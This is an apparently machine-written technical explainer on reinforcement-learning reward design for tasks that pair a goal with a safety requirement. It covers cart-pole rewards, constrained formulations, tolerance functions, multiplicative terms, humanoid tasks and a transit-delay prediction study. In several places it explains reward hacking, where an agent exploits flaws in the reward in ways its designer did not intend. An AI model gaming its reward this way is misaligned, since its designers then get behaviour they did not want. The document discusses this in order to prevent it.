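# Reward functions for tasks that combine a goal with a safety requirement

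## Goals, safety requirements and the reward an agent learns from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The designer writes a rule, the reward function, that returns a number after every move, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total. Engineers use the method to teach robots to walk and drones to fly, and AI companies use it to train language models.

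Most tasks set for a learning agent combine a goal with a safety requirement. A robot should walk without falling over, and a language model should answer without helping anyone do harm. In the standard set-up, the reward is a single number at each step, so the designer must either combine both demands in that number or handle one of them outside the reward.

### States, actions and return

At each time step, the agent receives the state, a description of the situation such as a robot's joint angles and speeds. It then picks an action, such as a force for each motor. The environment, simulated or real, produces a new state and a reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and it is now usually a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting state to a stop.

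The quantity that training pushes up is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) gives the usual rule of thumb that the agent effectively looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so γ = 0.99 means about 100 steps. Because most environments are partly random, the algorithm tries to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over many episodes. A policy with the highest possible expected return is optimal.

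Sutton and Barto write in the field's standard textbook, in a passage that Roy quotes, that "the agent always learns to maximize its reward". Only the reward counts, so if the reward function has no term for shaking, a robot that shakes scores as well as one that moves smoothly. Designers tend to picture a few situations when they write a reward, and the agent later ends up in others, where the same reward can favour behaviour that nobody wanted (reward hacking).

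### A cart and a pole

The small task of balancing a pole on a cart illustrates most of the choices. The cart slides along a straight track with the pole hinged on top, and a motor pushes the cart left or right. The pole falls if left alone. The state consists of the cart's position, the pole's angle and the speeds of both, and the action is the motor force. The goal is to keep the pole upright.

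Besides the goal of keeping the pole up, the task has three stability conditions: the cart should stay near the centre of the track, the pole should turn slowly, and the motor force should stay small. A cart that keeps the pole up by racing in one direction will run out of track, and a motor that jerks at full power will wear out.

Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2020) describe dm_control, DeepMind's software package for simulated control tasks, which includes two variants of this task. In the balance variant the pole starts almost vertical, and in the swing-up variant it starts hanging down, so the agent must first swing it up. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and depends on all four quantities. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a flawless one would total 1,000 before discounting. Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, has a similar task called *Inverted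 Pendulum* with a much simpler reward of +1 for every step on which the pole is within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of vertical. A cart that wanders therefore earns the same reward as one that stays at the centre while the pole stays up.

### Three meanings of "safe"

People use the word "safety" for requirements of different strength. Using little motor force is a preference, since the designer will accept a hard push if it keeps the pole from falling. "The cart may hit the end of the track in at most one episode in a hundred" is a limit on how often something may happen. "The cart must never hit a hand resting on the track" is a prohibition.

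Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, use a similar scale, on which a method encourages safety, achieves it with a stated probability, or guarantees it. They put limits on the *average* cost of an episode in the weakest class, alongside plain penalties. This makes sense because a limit on the average still allows any single run to go badly. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar distinction, giving a cap on a mobile robot's crashes per run as an example of a "soft" constraint and "never crash into pedestrians" as a "hard" one. Readers therefore have to check whether "soft constraint" means a preference or a limit.

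A reward function expresses a preference directly. For example, the designer subtracts a multiple of the motor force from the score for uprightness, and the multiplier sets how much uprightness a unit of force is worth.

Limits on violations are harder to express in a single reward. In an invented example, a rule allows at most three violations per episode on average. A cautious policy earns 10 from the goal with no violations, a brisk one earns 11 with three, and a reckless one earns 20 with four. The designer wants brisk ranked first, cautious second and reckless last. A single reward that subtracts a fixed amount p per violation cannot produce this order. Brisk beats cautious only if 11 − 3p is more than 10, so p must be below 1/3, but cautious beats reckless only if 10 is more than 20 − 4p, so p must be above 2.5.

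Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single reward that depends only on the current state and action can rank all policies in the same order as a rule about several returns only if that rule amounts to a weighted sum of the returns. "Maximise one return while keeping another above a threshold" does not, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy already meets. The result applies only when the reward must reproduce the whole ranking. If the designer needs only one particular policy to rank first, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, then some reward will rank it first. But finding that reward will often require already knowing the policy, which leaves little for the agent to learn.

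The usual remedy is to keep the safety cost out of the reward and constrain it separately. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven ways to write that constraint, from a cap on the expected total cost of an episode to a threshold that must hold at every step with probability 1.

Limiting the probability of an unsafe episode is different from limiting the average number of unsafe steps. Suppose a robot falls in one episode out of 100 and then lies on the floor for 50 steps. The probability of an unsafe episode is 0.01, but the average number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.5. The average can never be smaller than the probability, so limiting the average also limits the probability, but more strictly than necessary. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with humanoid and flying robots,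 uses this relationship to define a cost for each step. If δ is the failure probability that the designer will tolerate over steps 0 to T, each unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe step has a cost of −δ/(T + 1). Over a whole episode, the costs add up to the number of unsafe steps minus δ. Keeping the average total at or below zero therefore keeps the probability of any unsafe step at or below δ. Discounting weakens this guarantee slightly, by an amount that vanishes as γ approaches 1. A robot can still meet the probability limit and fail the cost limit. With δ = 0.01, the robot in the example does so because it averages 0.5 unsafe steps per episode, and the cost limit allows only 0.01.

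In principle, no finite penalty is large enough to enforce a prohibition. A penalty of 1,000 for an event with one chance in 10,000 lowers the expected return by 0.1, so a policy that gains 0.2 on the goal by running the risk has a higher expected return than one that avoids it. The agent also breaks the prohibition during training, because it learns about the penalty by incurring it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that methods that put safety into the objective leave the agent free to try any action in any state. Most research on safe reinforcement learning uses such methods.

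Engineers who need to prohibit unsafe actions outright generally add a filter that checks each action before the robot carries it out. Many of these methods need an accurate model of how the robot moves. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where one violation is catastrophic, such as a car collision, and considers soft ones adequate for cases such as a slight overshoot in speed. It advises combining them, with safety terms in the reward during training and a hard filter once the system is running.

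### The behaviour wanted and the reward written

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe a designer, Alice, who wants a learning agent, Bob, to do a task. Alice first decides what the task is, then writes a reward function to convey it to Bob. The second step can fail because she writes a bad reward function or because no suitable one exists.

One example has two states with two actions in each. Alice accepts every policy except the one that takes action 2 in both states, and she wants the three acceptable policies to be equally good. This could mean that either of two shortcuts is fine, but not both. No reward that depends only on the present step can express this task. If switching to action 2 in either state alone doesn't lower a policy's value, then switching in both doesn't either, so the forbidden policy ties for best. Such a reward can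 work if Alice lets the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each is better than the forbidden one. Other tasks need a different kind of objective, and there is no obvious single replacement. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective and proves that several of them can each express a task that the others in that group cannot.

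Besides stating the task, reward can help the agent learn how to do it. Abel and colleagues describe rewards that serve as "bread crumbs" to help the agent find a solution. For example, DeepMind's package has a version of the swing-up task that gives reward only while the cart is near the centre and the pole is within about six degrees of vertical. This reflects what the designer wants, but an untrained policy that pushes the cart at random will rarely earn any reward, which leaves the algorithm with almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add reward for partial progress, such as raising the pole halfway. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) notes that agents often need frequent, informative reward to find a rare or delayed objective within a practical amount of training.

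The added reward is summed with all the others, so the agent cannot distinguish it from the reward for reaching the goal. Potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in a function of the state, does not change which policies are best, but other additions can. Roy observes that making a reward quick to learn from often conflicts with making it match the designer's intentions.

### Same best policy, different agent

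Two reward functions with the same best policy may produce quite different agents, because training stops when the money or time runs out. If training could go on forever, the functions would be interchangeable.

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, measured how much learning varies between reward functions that share the same best policy. They used a small grid with a goal square and a lava square, where one move in five slips sideways. They generated about 10 million random reward functions and kept the 5,000 under which the intended route was the best policy. Under each of these, they ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of the value of every action in every state, for 10,000 steps. They then counted the steps on which the agent's preferred action was the intended one, and found that the counts varied widely.

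They also computed a reward designed for speed. The textbook values for this grid are −0.04 per step, +1 for the goal and −1 for the lava; the computed values were −0.0223, +0.6119 and −1. Changing only these values modestly increased the number of correct actions over 100,000 steps, from 83,666 to 88,364.

A corridor of 60 squares illustrates the cause. One reward function gives +1 at the far end and nothing on the way, while another gives −1 for every step until the agent arrives. Both make "keep walking right" the best policy. With γ = 0.95, the discounted value of the +1 from the start is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485, and wasting one step reduces it by roughly 0.0024. Under the step penalty, a wasted step lowers the return by about 0.0485, twenty times as much. The larger the gap between the right action and the wrong one, the less an error in the agent's estimates matters. The penalty also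 drives exploration, since the agent moves away from actions that have already been penalized, whereas with only a distant reward it wanders at random until it reaches the end. In the experiments of Sowerby and colleagues, the step penalty performed clearly better.

More feedback is not always better, though. When the step penalty was reduced from 1 to 0.7 on every third square to create a row of equal milestones, the agent learned more slowly than with a step penalty, a reward at the end and no milestones. These are toy problems, so the sizes of the effects should not be assumed to hold for a walking robot.

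There is another reason why a shared best policy is not enough, and it is probably more important for safety. In robotics, as Skalse and Abate argue, training seldom finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank flawed policies properly. For example, a training budget might allow only two kinds of cart-pole agent, one that holds the pole perfectly but drifts towards the end of the track and one that stays centred but lets the pole sway. Two reward functions can share the same ideal agent, which does neither, and still rank these two differently. The designer would then get a different agent depending on which reward function was used.

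### What the designer has to decide

How a reward function ranks flawed policies depends largely on three decisions, and existing cart-pole tasks differ on all three. One is how to score each quantity. Gymnasium's task gives full reward whenever the pole is within 0.2 radians of upright, whereas DeepMind's standard version lowers the score gradually as the pole tilts.

Reward functions also differ in how they combine scores. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.cartpole*, a robotics simulator's adaptation of the DeepMind task, multiplies four scores, for an upright pole, a centred cart, a small force and a slow pole. The RAI Institute's cart-pole reward covers much the same things but adds up four penalties, so a perfect step has a reward of zero. When scores are multiplied, a low one also reduces how much the others contribute, whereas an added penalty lowers the total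 only by its own amount.

Designers also have to decide what happens when the agent fails. DeepMind's episodes run for the full 1,000 steps even if the pole falls, so an agent that drops it loses reward while it is down but can earn more by swinging it back up. ManiSkill's balance task counts the attempt as failed once the pole drops below the horizontal. A designer can also end the episode at that point, in which case the agent loses any reward, or avoids any penalties, that the remaining steps would have brought.

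## Scoring one quantity with a bounded tolerance function

A tolerance function turns one measurement, such as a pole's angle or a robot's speed, into a score between 0 and 1. The score is 1 while the measurement is inside a target interval and falls towards 0 as the measurement moves away from it. The best-known version comes from the DeepMind Control Suite, the collection of tasks that includes DeepMind's cart and pole. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) used it in *DeepMind Control Suite* to keep the reward in almost every task between 0 and 1.

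### Interval, margin and distance

The designer first chooses the interval. If the cart had to stay within 0.1 m of the track's centre, for example, the interval would run from −0.1 to 0.1 m. The interval can also be a single point, if only one exact value is acceptable, or have no upper limit, as in "at least 10 metres per second".

The designer then chooses a margin, which is a distance outside the interval, and the score the function should give at that distance. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards.common*, an adaptation of DeepMind's function, sets this score to 0.1 by default. A margin of zero gives a hard step, as in the Control Suite's pendulum task, where the reward is 1 when the pole is within 30 degrees of vertical and 0 otherwise.

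The code measures how far the quantity lies beyond the nearest end of the interval and divides that distance by the margin to get d. With a margin of 0.5 m, a cart 0.35 m from the centre is 0.25 m outside the interval, so d = 0.5. A cart 1.1 m from the centre has d = 2. A fall-off curve then converts d into a score.

Changing either the margin or the value at the margin only stretches or squeezes the curve. A Gaussian curve that reaches 0.1 at 0.5 m is identical to one that reaches 0.01 at about 0.71 m. It is therefore hard to tell how strict the score is from the margin alone.

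### The fall-off curves

The table gives the usual curves. Each equals 1 at the edge of the interval and falls to v, the value at the margin, when d = 1. The constant s depends on v, and the numbers shown are for v = 0.1.

| Curve | Score at distance d | d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | v^(d²) | 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/cosh(sd), with s = arccosh(1/v) | 0.43 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
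| Long-tailed | 1/(1 + (1/v − 1)d²) | 0.31 | 0.1 | 0.027 |
| Tanh-squared | 1 − tanh²(sd), with s = arctanh(√(1 − v)) | 0.48 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| Cosine | (1 + cos(sd))/2 until it reaches 0, with s = arccos(2v − 1) | 0.66 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Quadratic | 1 − (1 − v)d² until it reaches 0 | 0.78 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Linear | 1 − (1 − v)d until it reaches 0 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0 |

Anyone who borrows the function should check which curves the code implements. ManiSkill's version has the Gaussian, quadratic and linear curves as above. Its documentation also lists the long-tailed, cosine and tanh-squared curves, but selecting one of them raises an error.

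Its hyperbolic curve runs without errors but gives the wrong scores. The code computes 1/(1 + e^(sd)) with s = arccosh(1/v), a constant meant for 1/cosh(sd). As a result, the score drops from 1 to 0.5 as soon as the quantity leaves the interval, where the designer expected a gradual decline. At the margin, the score is 0.048 rather than 0.1.

### Starting far from the target

Most reinforcement learning algorithms have no access to the reward formula. They compare the returns of behaviors the agent has tried, so a curve is useful at a given distance only if a small improvement there noticeably changes the return.

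Suppose the cart is 1.1 m from the centre, two margins out, and one attempt brings it 5 cm closer. The Gaussian score rises from 0.0001 to about 0.00025, and the long-tailed score from 0.027 to 0.030. If the cart stays there for 100 steps, the improvement adds up to about 0.015 under the Gaussian and 0.28 under the long-tailed curve. Random variation in the pole's score could easily hide the smaller amount. At three margins, the Gaussian score is one billionth, while the long-tailed score is still 0.012.

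The linear, quadratic and cosine curves are worse in this respect. With a value of 0.1 at the margin, they fall to zero between 1.05 and 1.26 times the margin, depending on the curve, and stay there. An agent that starts beyond that point can find the sloping part only by chance.

In the Control Suite's swimmer task, a chain of links has to bring its nose to a target. Tassa and colleagues made the reward fall with distance along a Lorentzian, the bell-shaped curve that the table calls long-tailed. Within the margin, this curve gives lower scores than a Gaussian. At half a margin, for example, it gives 0.31, compared with 0.56 for the Gaussian. Whether that matters depends on how much drift the designer will accept.

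Widening the margin also restores the signal. With a margin of 2 m instead of 0.5 m, the cart at 1.1 m is half a margin outside the interval and scores 0.56 on the Gaussian curve. But the score barely changes with small errors. A cart 10 cm outside the interval loses 0.09 per step with the narrow margin and less than 0.01 with the wide one, so the agent has little reason to correct the last few centimetres.

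### Inside the interval, nothing more to earn

Once the quantity reaches the interval, the term saturates, and further change in the same direction adds no reward. For example, the reward for the Control Suite's cheetah, a two-legged running robot, is its forward speed divided by 10, cut off at 0 and 1. This is a tolerance function with an interval from 10 m/s upwards, a margin of 10 m/s and a linear curve that reaches 0 at the margin. Running at 12 m/s gets the same reward as running at 10 m/s, so the reward gives the agent no reason to risk a fall for the extra speed.

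Saturation can also leave room for a second part of the task. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to walk up to a target and place its gripper there. One reward term scores how close the robot's body is to the target:

score = exp(−(distance − 0.3)/0.5), capped at 1

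The score is 0.37 at 0.8 m and stays at 1 from 0.3 m inwards. Without this cap, the robot could keep raising its score by moving its body closer, until the arm could no longer reach the target comfortably. The cap lets the robot put its body wherever suits the arm within 0.3 m. This geometric argument is convincing, but the comparisons that Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues describe vary the safety limits, the terrain and the soil, not the cap.

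The same flatness is a problem when the interval contains states the designer would not accept. A pendulum leaning at 29 degrees gets the same reward as an upright one. The Control Suite's humanoid tasks set a desired horizontal speed of 0, 1 or 10 m/s, and Tassa and colleagues note that running backwards or sideways is also a possible solution. They consider this an advantage because it lets researchers study how agents explore different solutions, but it would be a disadvantage for someone building a robot to walk down a corridor.

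Narrowing the interval helps only if the score measures the right quantity. No interval for horizontal speed will rule out running backwards, since a robot can run at the same speed in either direction. The designer has to score forward velocity instead, or add a term for the direction the robot faces.

### Keeping one term from swamping the others

Bounding a term also limits how much it can add to the total. Suppose a designer adds a robot's speed in metres per second to an uprightness score between 0 and 1. A robot that lurches at 12 m/s with an uprightness of 0.2 earns 12.2 per step, and a robot that runs steadily at 10 m/s with perfect uprightness earns 11. If the cheetah's capped score replaces the raw speed, both robots score 1 for speed, so the lurching robot earns 1.2 and the steady one earns 2.

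When every term lies between 0 and 1, its weight is the most it can add to the reward in one step. For a robot on the Moon, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues give tracking of the target pose a weight of 5 and stability a weight of 0.4. Raising the pose score by 0.08 therefore adds as much reward as going from the worst stability to the best. The stability weight can be this small because they enforce the limits on falls and collisions with a separate mechanism, so this term only has to encourage stability.

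Tassa and colleagues also point out that averages and products of such scores stay between 0 and 1, which makes results comparable across tasks. One task in the Control Suite, a row of connected masses, has a reward that is quadratic in the positions and the controls. They left it out of the benchmark because its reward and controls are unbounded.

The obvious alternative to a tolerance function is the negative distance, a reward of −e where e is the error. It needs no interval or margin, and reducing the error by a centimetre raises the reward by the same amount at any distance, so an agent that starts far away still gets a signal. But a large enough error outweighs every other term in the reward, and one error of 1,000 units lowers the total reward as much as a hundred errors of 10. A tolerance function avoids this by giving nearly the same reward to all errors well beyond the margin.

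### Three rewards for predicting train delays

In *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*, Fang, Zha and Di (2025) provide a direct comparison on a task without a robot. They trained language models to read service alerts from New York's subway and buses and predict how many minutes each disruption would last. Half of the 21,092 disruptions in their data lasted 13 minutes or less, but the mean was 42.6 minutes and the longest took more than two and a half days.

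They compared three rewards, where e is the error in minutes and δ is a tolerance:

- Negative error: −e.
- Binary: 1 if e is below δ, otherwise 0.
- Shaped: 1 − (e/δ)^α, or 0 if that is negative.

The shaped reward is a tolerance function whose interval is a single point and whose score reaches 0 at the margin δ. It is the linear curve when α = 1 and the quadratic curve when α = 2, and it approaches the binary reward as α grows.

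In the main comparison, δ was 30 minutes and α was 1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, was trained for 100 steps. The percentages below are the shares of predictions within 5 and 10 minutes of the true duration.

| Reward in training | Within 5 minutes | Within 10 minutes | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped | 43% | 64% | 38.5 min |
| Negative error | 42% | 61% | 39.4 min |
| Binary | 39% | 55% | 40.6 min |

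In relative terms, the binary reward lowered five-minute accuracy by 10.6% and the negative error lowered it by 2.9%. Training on the negative error did not produce the smallest average error, even though that reward measures average error.

The way the algorithms process rewards may explain some of this. For each alert, the model writes eight predictions, and the algorithm scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's spread. In an invented group of four predictions with errors of 5, 10, 20 and 1,000 minutes, the negative error gives relative scores of 0.59, 0.58, 0.56 and −1.73. The 1,000-minute error increases the spread so much that the other three predictions score almost the same. The binary reward gives similar scores, with 0.58 for each of the first three and −1.73 for the last. Under the shaped reward the scores are 1.17, 0.65,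 −0.39 and −1.43, so the model learns that an error of 5 minutes is better than one of 20.

Another weakness of the binary reward on these data is its wide interval. A model that answers "20 minutes" to every alert without reading it would be within 30 minutes of the truth, and earn full reward, for every disruption shorter than 50 minutes, which is well over half of them. Fang and colleagues report that several runs with the binary reward lost accuracy near the end of training.

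The case against the binary reward looks fairly solid. When Fang and colleagues switched from DAPO, the training algorithm in the main comparison, to a related one called GRPO, five-minute accuracy with the binary reward was 13.2% below the same baseline. The case against the negative error is much weaker. Its gap of 2.9% is hardly larger than the difference between two entries for what appears to be the same set-up, GRPO with the shaped reward, which is listed once at 2.4% below the baseline and once at 0.2% above it. Fang and colleagues also expected the negative error to risk a collapse in training, but the results don't show one.

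The width of the tolerance mattered more than the choice between shaped reward and negative error. With another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and α = 2, a tolerance of 10 minutes put 47% of predictions within 5 minutes of the truth. Widening the tolerance to 30 minutes lowered that share by a relative 11.3% but also lowered the average error by 2.9%. A narrow tolerance rewards only near-perfect predictions, so the model gets more alerts almost right but misses others by more.

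The best conventional statistical model in the study had a much lower average error, 30.9 minutes, but put only 35% of its predictions within 5 minutes. A bounded reward gives the same score to a miss of 40 minutes and a miss of 4,000, which may contribute to the language models' larger average error. It cannot be the only cause, because the model trained on the negative error did no better.

### Widths that shrink with the error

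The lunar robot needs a wide margin and a narrow one in the same episode. Its gripper may start 2.5 m from the target and should end within a few centimetres of it. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues score the position error e, in metres, with an exponential curve:

score = exp(−e/σ)

The width σ serves as the margin and is the distance at which the score has fallen to about 0.37. With σ fixed at 0.5 m, the robot gets a small but usable score of 0.007 at 2.5 m, and improving from 10 cm to 2 cm raises the score by only 0.14. With σ fixed at 0.025 m, the same improvement raises the score by 0.43, but the score at 2.5 m is effectively zero, so it doesn't indicate which way the robot should walk.

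They fix this by letting σ depend on the current error. The table shows the width they use in each band and the score at the band's far and near ends.

| Position error | Width σ | Score at the far end | Score at the near end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m or more | 0.5 | 0.007 (at 2.5 m) | 0.22 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 m | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 m | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 0.10 to 0.25 m | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
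| 0.05 to 0.10 m | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Below 0.05 m | 0.025 | 0.14 | 1 |

Within each band, the score rises steeply as the error shrinks, so a small improvement always raises the robot's score. The required precision also increases as the robot performs better, so the designer doesn't have to schedule the increase.

The score drops each time the robot crosses into a narrower band. At 10 cm it falls from 0.51 to 0.14, and it does not return to 0.51 until the error is below 1.7 cm. On position alone, a gripper that stops at exactly 10 cm earns more than one that holds steady at 3 cm. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues acknowledge that the steps break the rule that a smaller error should always score higher, and they suggest a width that varies continuously. The trained robot's average position error was 3.22 cm, so it did not get stuck at 10 cm. Even so, a step like this creates an incentive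 for reward hacking, and a robot that found it harder to reach the last centimetre might well have stopped at 10 cm.

A continuous width does not solve the problem by itself. The score rises as the error falls only if e/σ falls too, so the width has to shrink more slowly than the error. If σ were simply proportional to e, the score would be the same at every distance. A width of half the square root of e does work, and it gives

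score = exp(−2√e)

This curve has no steps. It gives 0.04 at 2.5 m, about six times the score under the fixed width of 0.5 m. Improving from 10 cm to 2 cm raises the score by 0.22 instead of 0.14.

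## Combining terms by multiplication

Once every quantity has a score between 0 and 1, the designer needs to combine the scores into a single number for each step. The usual methods are to take a weighted sum or to multiply the scores. In *How to Train your Quadrotor*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) trained controllers for a small racing drone. They found that addition was more common but argued for multiplication, because a sum lets an agent neglect one requirement if it does well enough on another.

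Suppose a designer scores a walking robot on speed and uprightness. One robot dives forwards at full speed (1 and 0), one stands still (0 and 1), and one walks slowly with a stoop (0.5 and 0.5). Each robot's average score is 0.5. Multiplying the two scores instead gives 0, 0 and 0.25, so only the robot that is both moving and partly upright gets a reward.

### A soft "and"

If each score can only be 0 or 1, the product is a logical AND. The sparse-reward variants of DeepMind's cart-pole task multiply a 0-or-1 score for the cart's position by one for the pole's angle.

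When scores can fall between 0 and 1, the product is a t-norm, a rule used in fuzzy logic to combine statements that are partly true. Under any t-norm, the result is never higher than the lowest score, and combining a score with 1 leaves it unchanged. An average has neither property. For example, the average of 0.1 and 1 is 0.55, while their product is 0.1.

When terms are multiplied, a gain in one can still make up for a loss in another, but the changes are compared as percentages. For example, doubling the speed score makes up for halving the uprightness score. A drop from 0.9 to 0.8 on one requirement reduces the reward by 11%, while a drop from 0.2 to 0.1 halves it, so the same drop removes a larger share of the reward when the score is already low.

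When terms are multiplied, tripling one factor triples the whole reward, so it doesn't change how policies compare. Mysore and colleagues point out that this keeps terms from dominating merely because of their units. It also means that an ordinary weight can't change a factor's relative importance. To make a factor matter less, the designer can raise it to a power below 1 or rescale it to a narrower range, such as 0.8 to 1, where 0.8 is the factor's floor.

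### How much an improvement is worth

For a reward R = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ, raising f₁ by a small amount Δ raises the reward by

Δ × f₂ × … × fₙ

In a weighted sum, raising the first score by Δ always adds w₁Δ to the reward, whatever the other scores are. In a product of four factors, raising one by 0.1 adds 0.1 if the other three are 1, 0.0125 if they are all 0.5, and 0.001 if one of them is 0.01 and the other two are 1.

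A single factor near zero therefore makes the agent work on that factor first. Because the other factors are high, the reward rises steeply as the low one improves, but it barely changes when the others do. Learning is harder when two factors are near zero. If two are at 0.01 and the rest are perfect, improving either of the two by 0.1 raises the reward by only 0.001. With gains that small, the agent may not learn anything.

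### The cart-pole reward, factor by factor

DeepMind's standard cart-pole reward is a product of four factors.

| Factor | Formula | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Upright pole | (1 + cosine of the pole's angle from vertical)/2 | 0 |
| Centred cart | (1 + c)/2, where c is a Gaussian tolerance with a margin of 2 m | 0.5 |
| Slow pole | (1 + s)/2, where s is a Gaussian tolerance with a margin of 5 radians per second | 0.5 |
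| Small force | (4 + u)/5, where u is a quadratic tolerance that reaches 0 at full force | 0.8 |

A cart 2 m off centre has c = 0.1, so its factor is 0.55. A pole turning at 5 radians per second also gives a factor of 0.55. Full motor force gives 0.8, and a hanging pole gives 0.

If the pole is upright and every other term is at its minimum, the reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. Uprightness is the only term that can reach 0, so the reward is 0 when the pole hangs straight down, whatever the other terms are. The other terms' minimums also act as weights, since centring the cart can at most double the reward and going from full force to none can raise it by at most a quarter.

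Averaging the same four factors would reverse the ranking of these two cases. A pole hanging motionless under a centred cart with the motor off would score 0.75, while an upright pole with the other three factors at their lowest would score 0.70. An agent trained on the average could earn a fairly high reward by leaving the pole hanging.

The veto takes effect gradually, though. When every other term is at its maximum, tilting the pole 10 degrees from upright lowers the reward by less than 1%. A horizontal pole still earns 0.5, and the reward doesn't drop to 0.2 until the pole is 127 degrees from upright.

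In the swing-up variant, multiplication also makes the penalty for effort grow as the pole rises. When the pole is 30 degrees from the bottom, its factor is 0.067, and using full force reduces the reward for that step by about 0.013, compared with 0.2 once the pole is upright. The agent can therefore push hard while it swings the pole up and has a reason to use less force at the top, without any schedule in the code. Because the floors keep the product of the other three factors at 0.2 or above, raising the pole always keeps at least a fifth of its full value, even if the cart is far off centre and the motor is at full power.

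The same code handles versions with two or more poles, where the designer must also choose how to combine the poles' scores. The standard reward averages their uprightness, so one upright pole and one hanging pole give a factor of 0.5. For turning speed, it uses the lowest score, which belongs to the fastest pole. The infrequent reward multiplies the poles' uprightness scores, so it is zero unless every pole is up.

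### Humanoids that stand, walk and jump hurdles

The standing task in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, adapted from DeepMind's, multiplies scores for head height, an upright torso, staying in place and small forces. Only the force score has an explicit floor, again 0.8. Head height should be at least 1.4 m. A head 20 cm too low scores 0.47, and one 70 cm too low scores 0.0001. A horizontal torso still scores 0.53, so only the head score rules out lying down.

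In ManiSkill, the factor for staying in place is the average of two scores, one for the robot's speed along each horizontal axis. A robot running at 4 m/s exactly along one axis keeps a factor of 0.5, because its score on the other axis is perfect. At the same speed along the diagonal, the factor is 0.01. Averaging therefore lets a good score offset a bad one, which multiplying the terms was meant to prevent.

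For walking, the code multiplies forward speed, torso, head height and force, and then computes

reward = (1 + product)/2

The added 1 is a bonus for not having fallen. It keeps the whole reward at or above 0.5, so a robot that stands still earns 0.5 per step.

This doesn't change the ranking of policies that never fall, because every total is halved and then raised by the same amount. But the code ends the episode when the torso drops below 0.7 m. Ignoring discounting, a robot that walks perfectly and falls at step 400 earns 400, while one that stands still for all 1,000 steps earns 500. Under the product alone, they would earn 400 and 0. With the bonus, a robot that walks perfectly has to last more than 500 steps to earn more than one that stands still.

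Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *HumanoidBench*, built a set of 27 tasks for a simulated full-size humanoid and used similar products. In the hurdle task, the robot should run at 5 m/s and clear the hurdles in its way:

reward = posture × small effort × speed × collision factor

The collision factor is 0.1 while the robot touches a hurdle and 1 otherwise. Since none of the other factors can exceed 1, a robot in contact with a hurdle receives a reward of at most 0.1 on that step, however fast it runs.

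When a robot touches the hurdle, the collision factor cuts its reward by 90%. A perfect runner loses 0.9, the same as under a fixed penalty of 0.9, but a robot whose other factors multiply to 0.2 loses only 0.18. A clumsy robot early in training therefore has less incentive to avoid collisions than a skilled one.

The robot also loses reward only while it is touching a hurdle. A robot that runs perfectly but touches hurdles on 50 of 1,000 steps earns 955 instead of 1,000. The robots that Sferrazza and colleagues trained still ran into hurdles.

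Their pole task, in which the robot walks through a forest of thin poles, puts a sum inside the product:

reward = collision factor × (0.5 × stable standing + 0.5 × speed)

Collisions still affect the reward strongly, but standing and speed can now compensate for each other. A robot that stands still and touches nothing earns at least half the maximum reward. In the plain walking task, where Sferrazza and colleagues multiply standing by speed, a motionless robot is not guaranteed half the maximum.

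### Means, minimums and other products

Several other rules penalize a single bad score more than an average does. The table shows their results for the scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The last two columns show how much the reward changes if the agent improves one of the good scores and if it improves the bad one.

| Rule | Formula | Result | Raise one 0.9 to 1.0 | Raise the 0.1 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
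| Arithmetic mean | (a + b + c)/3 | 0.63 | +0.033 | +0.033 |
| Geometric mean | cube root of abc | 0.43 | +0.015 | +0.112 |
| Smooth minimum | average in which a score x has weight e^(−5x) | 0.13 | −0.004 | +0.112 |
| Minimum | lowest score | 0.10 | 0 | +0.100 |
| Hamacher product | ab/(a + b − ab), then the same with c | 0.098 | +0.001 | +0.094 |
| Product | abc | 0.081 | +0.009 | +0.081 |

Taking the minimum of the scores enforces priorities most strictly, because the reward depends only on the worst score and the agent gains nothing by improving any other. This is a drawback when the worst score is hard to improve, because the agent then learns nothing about the others.

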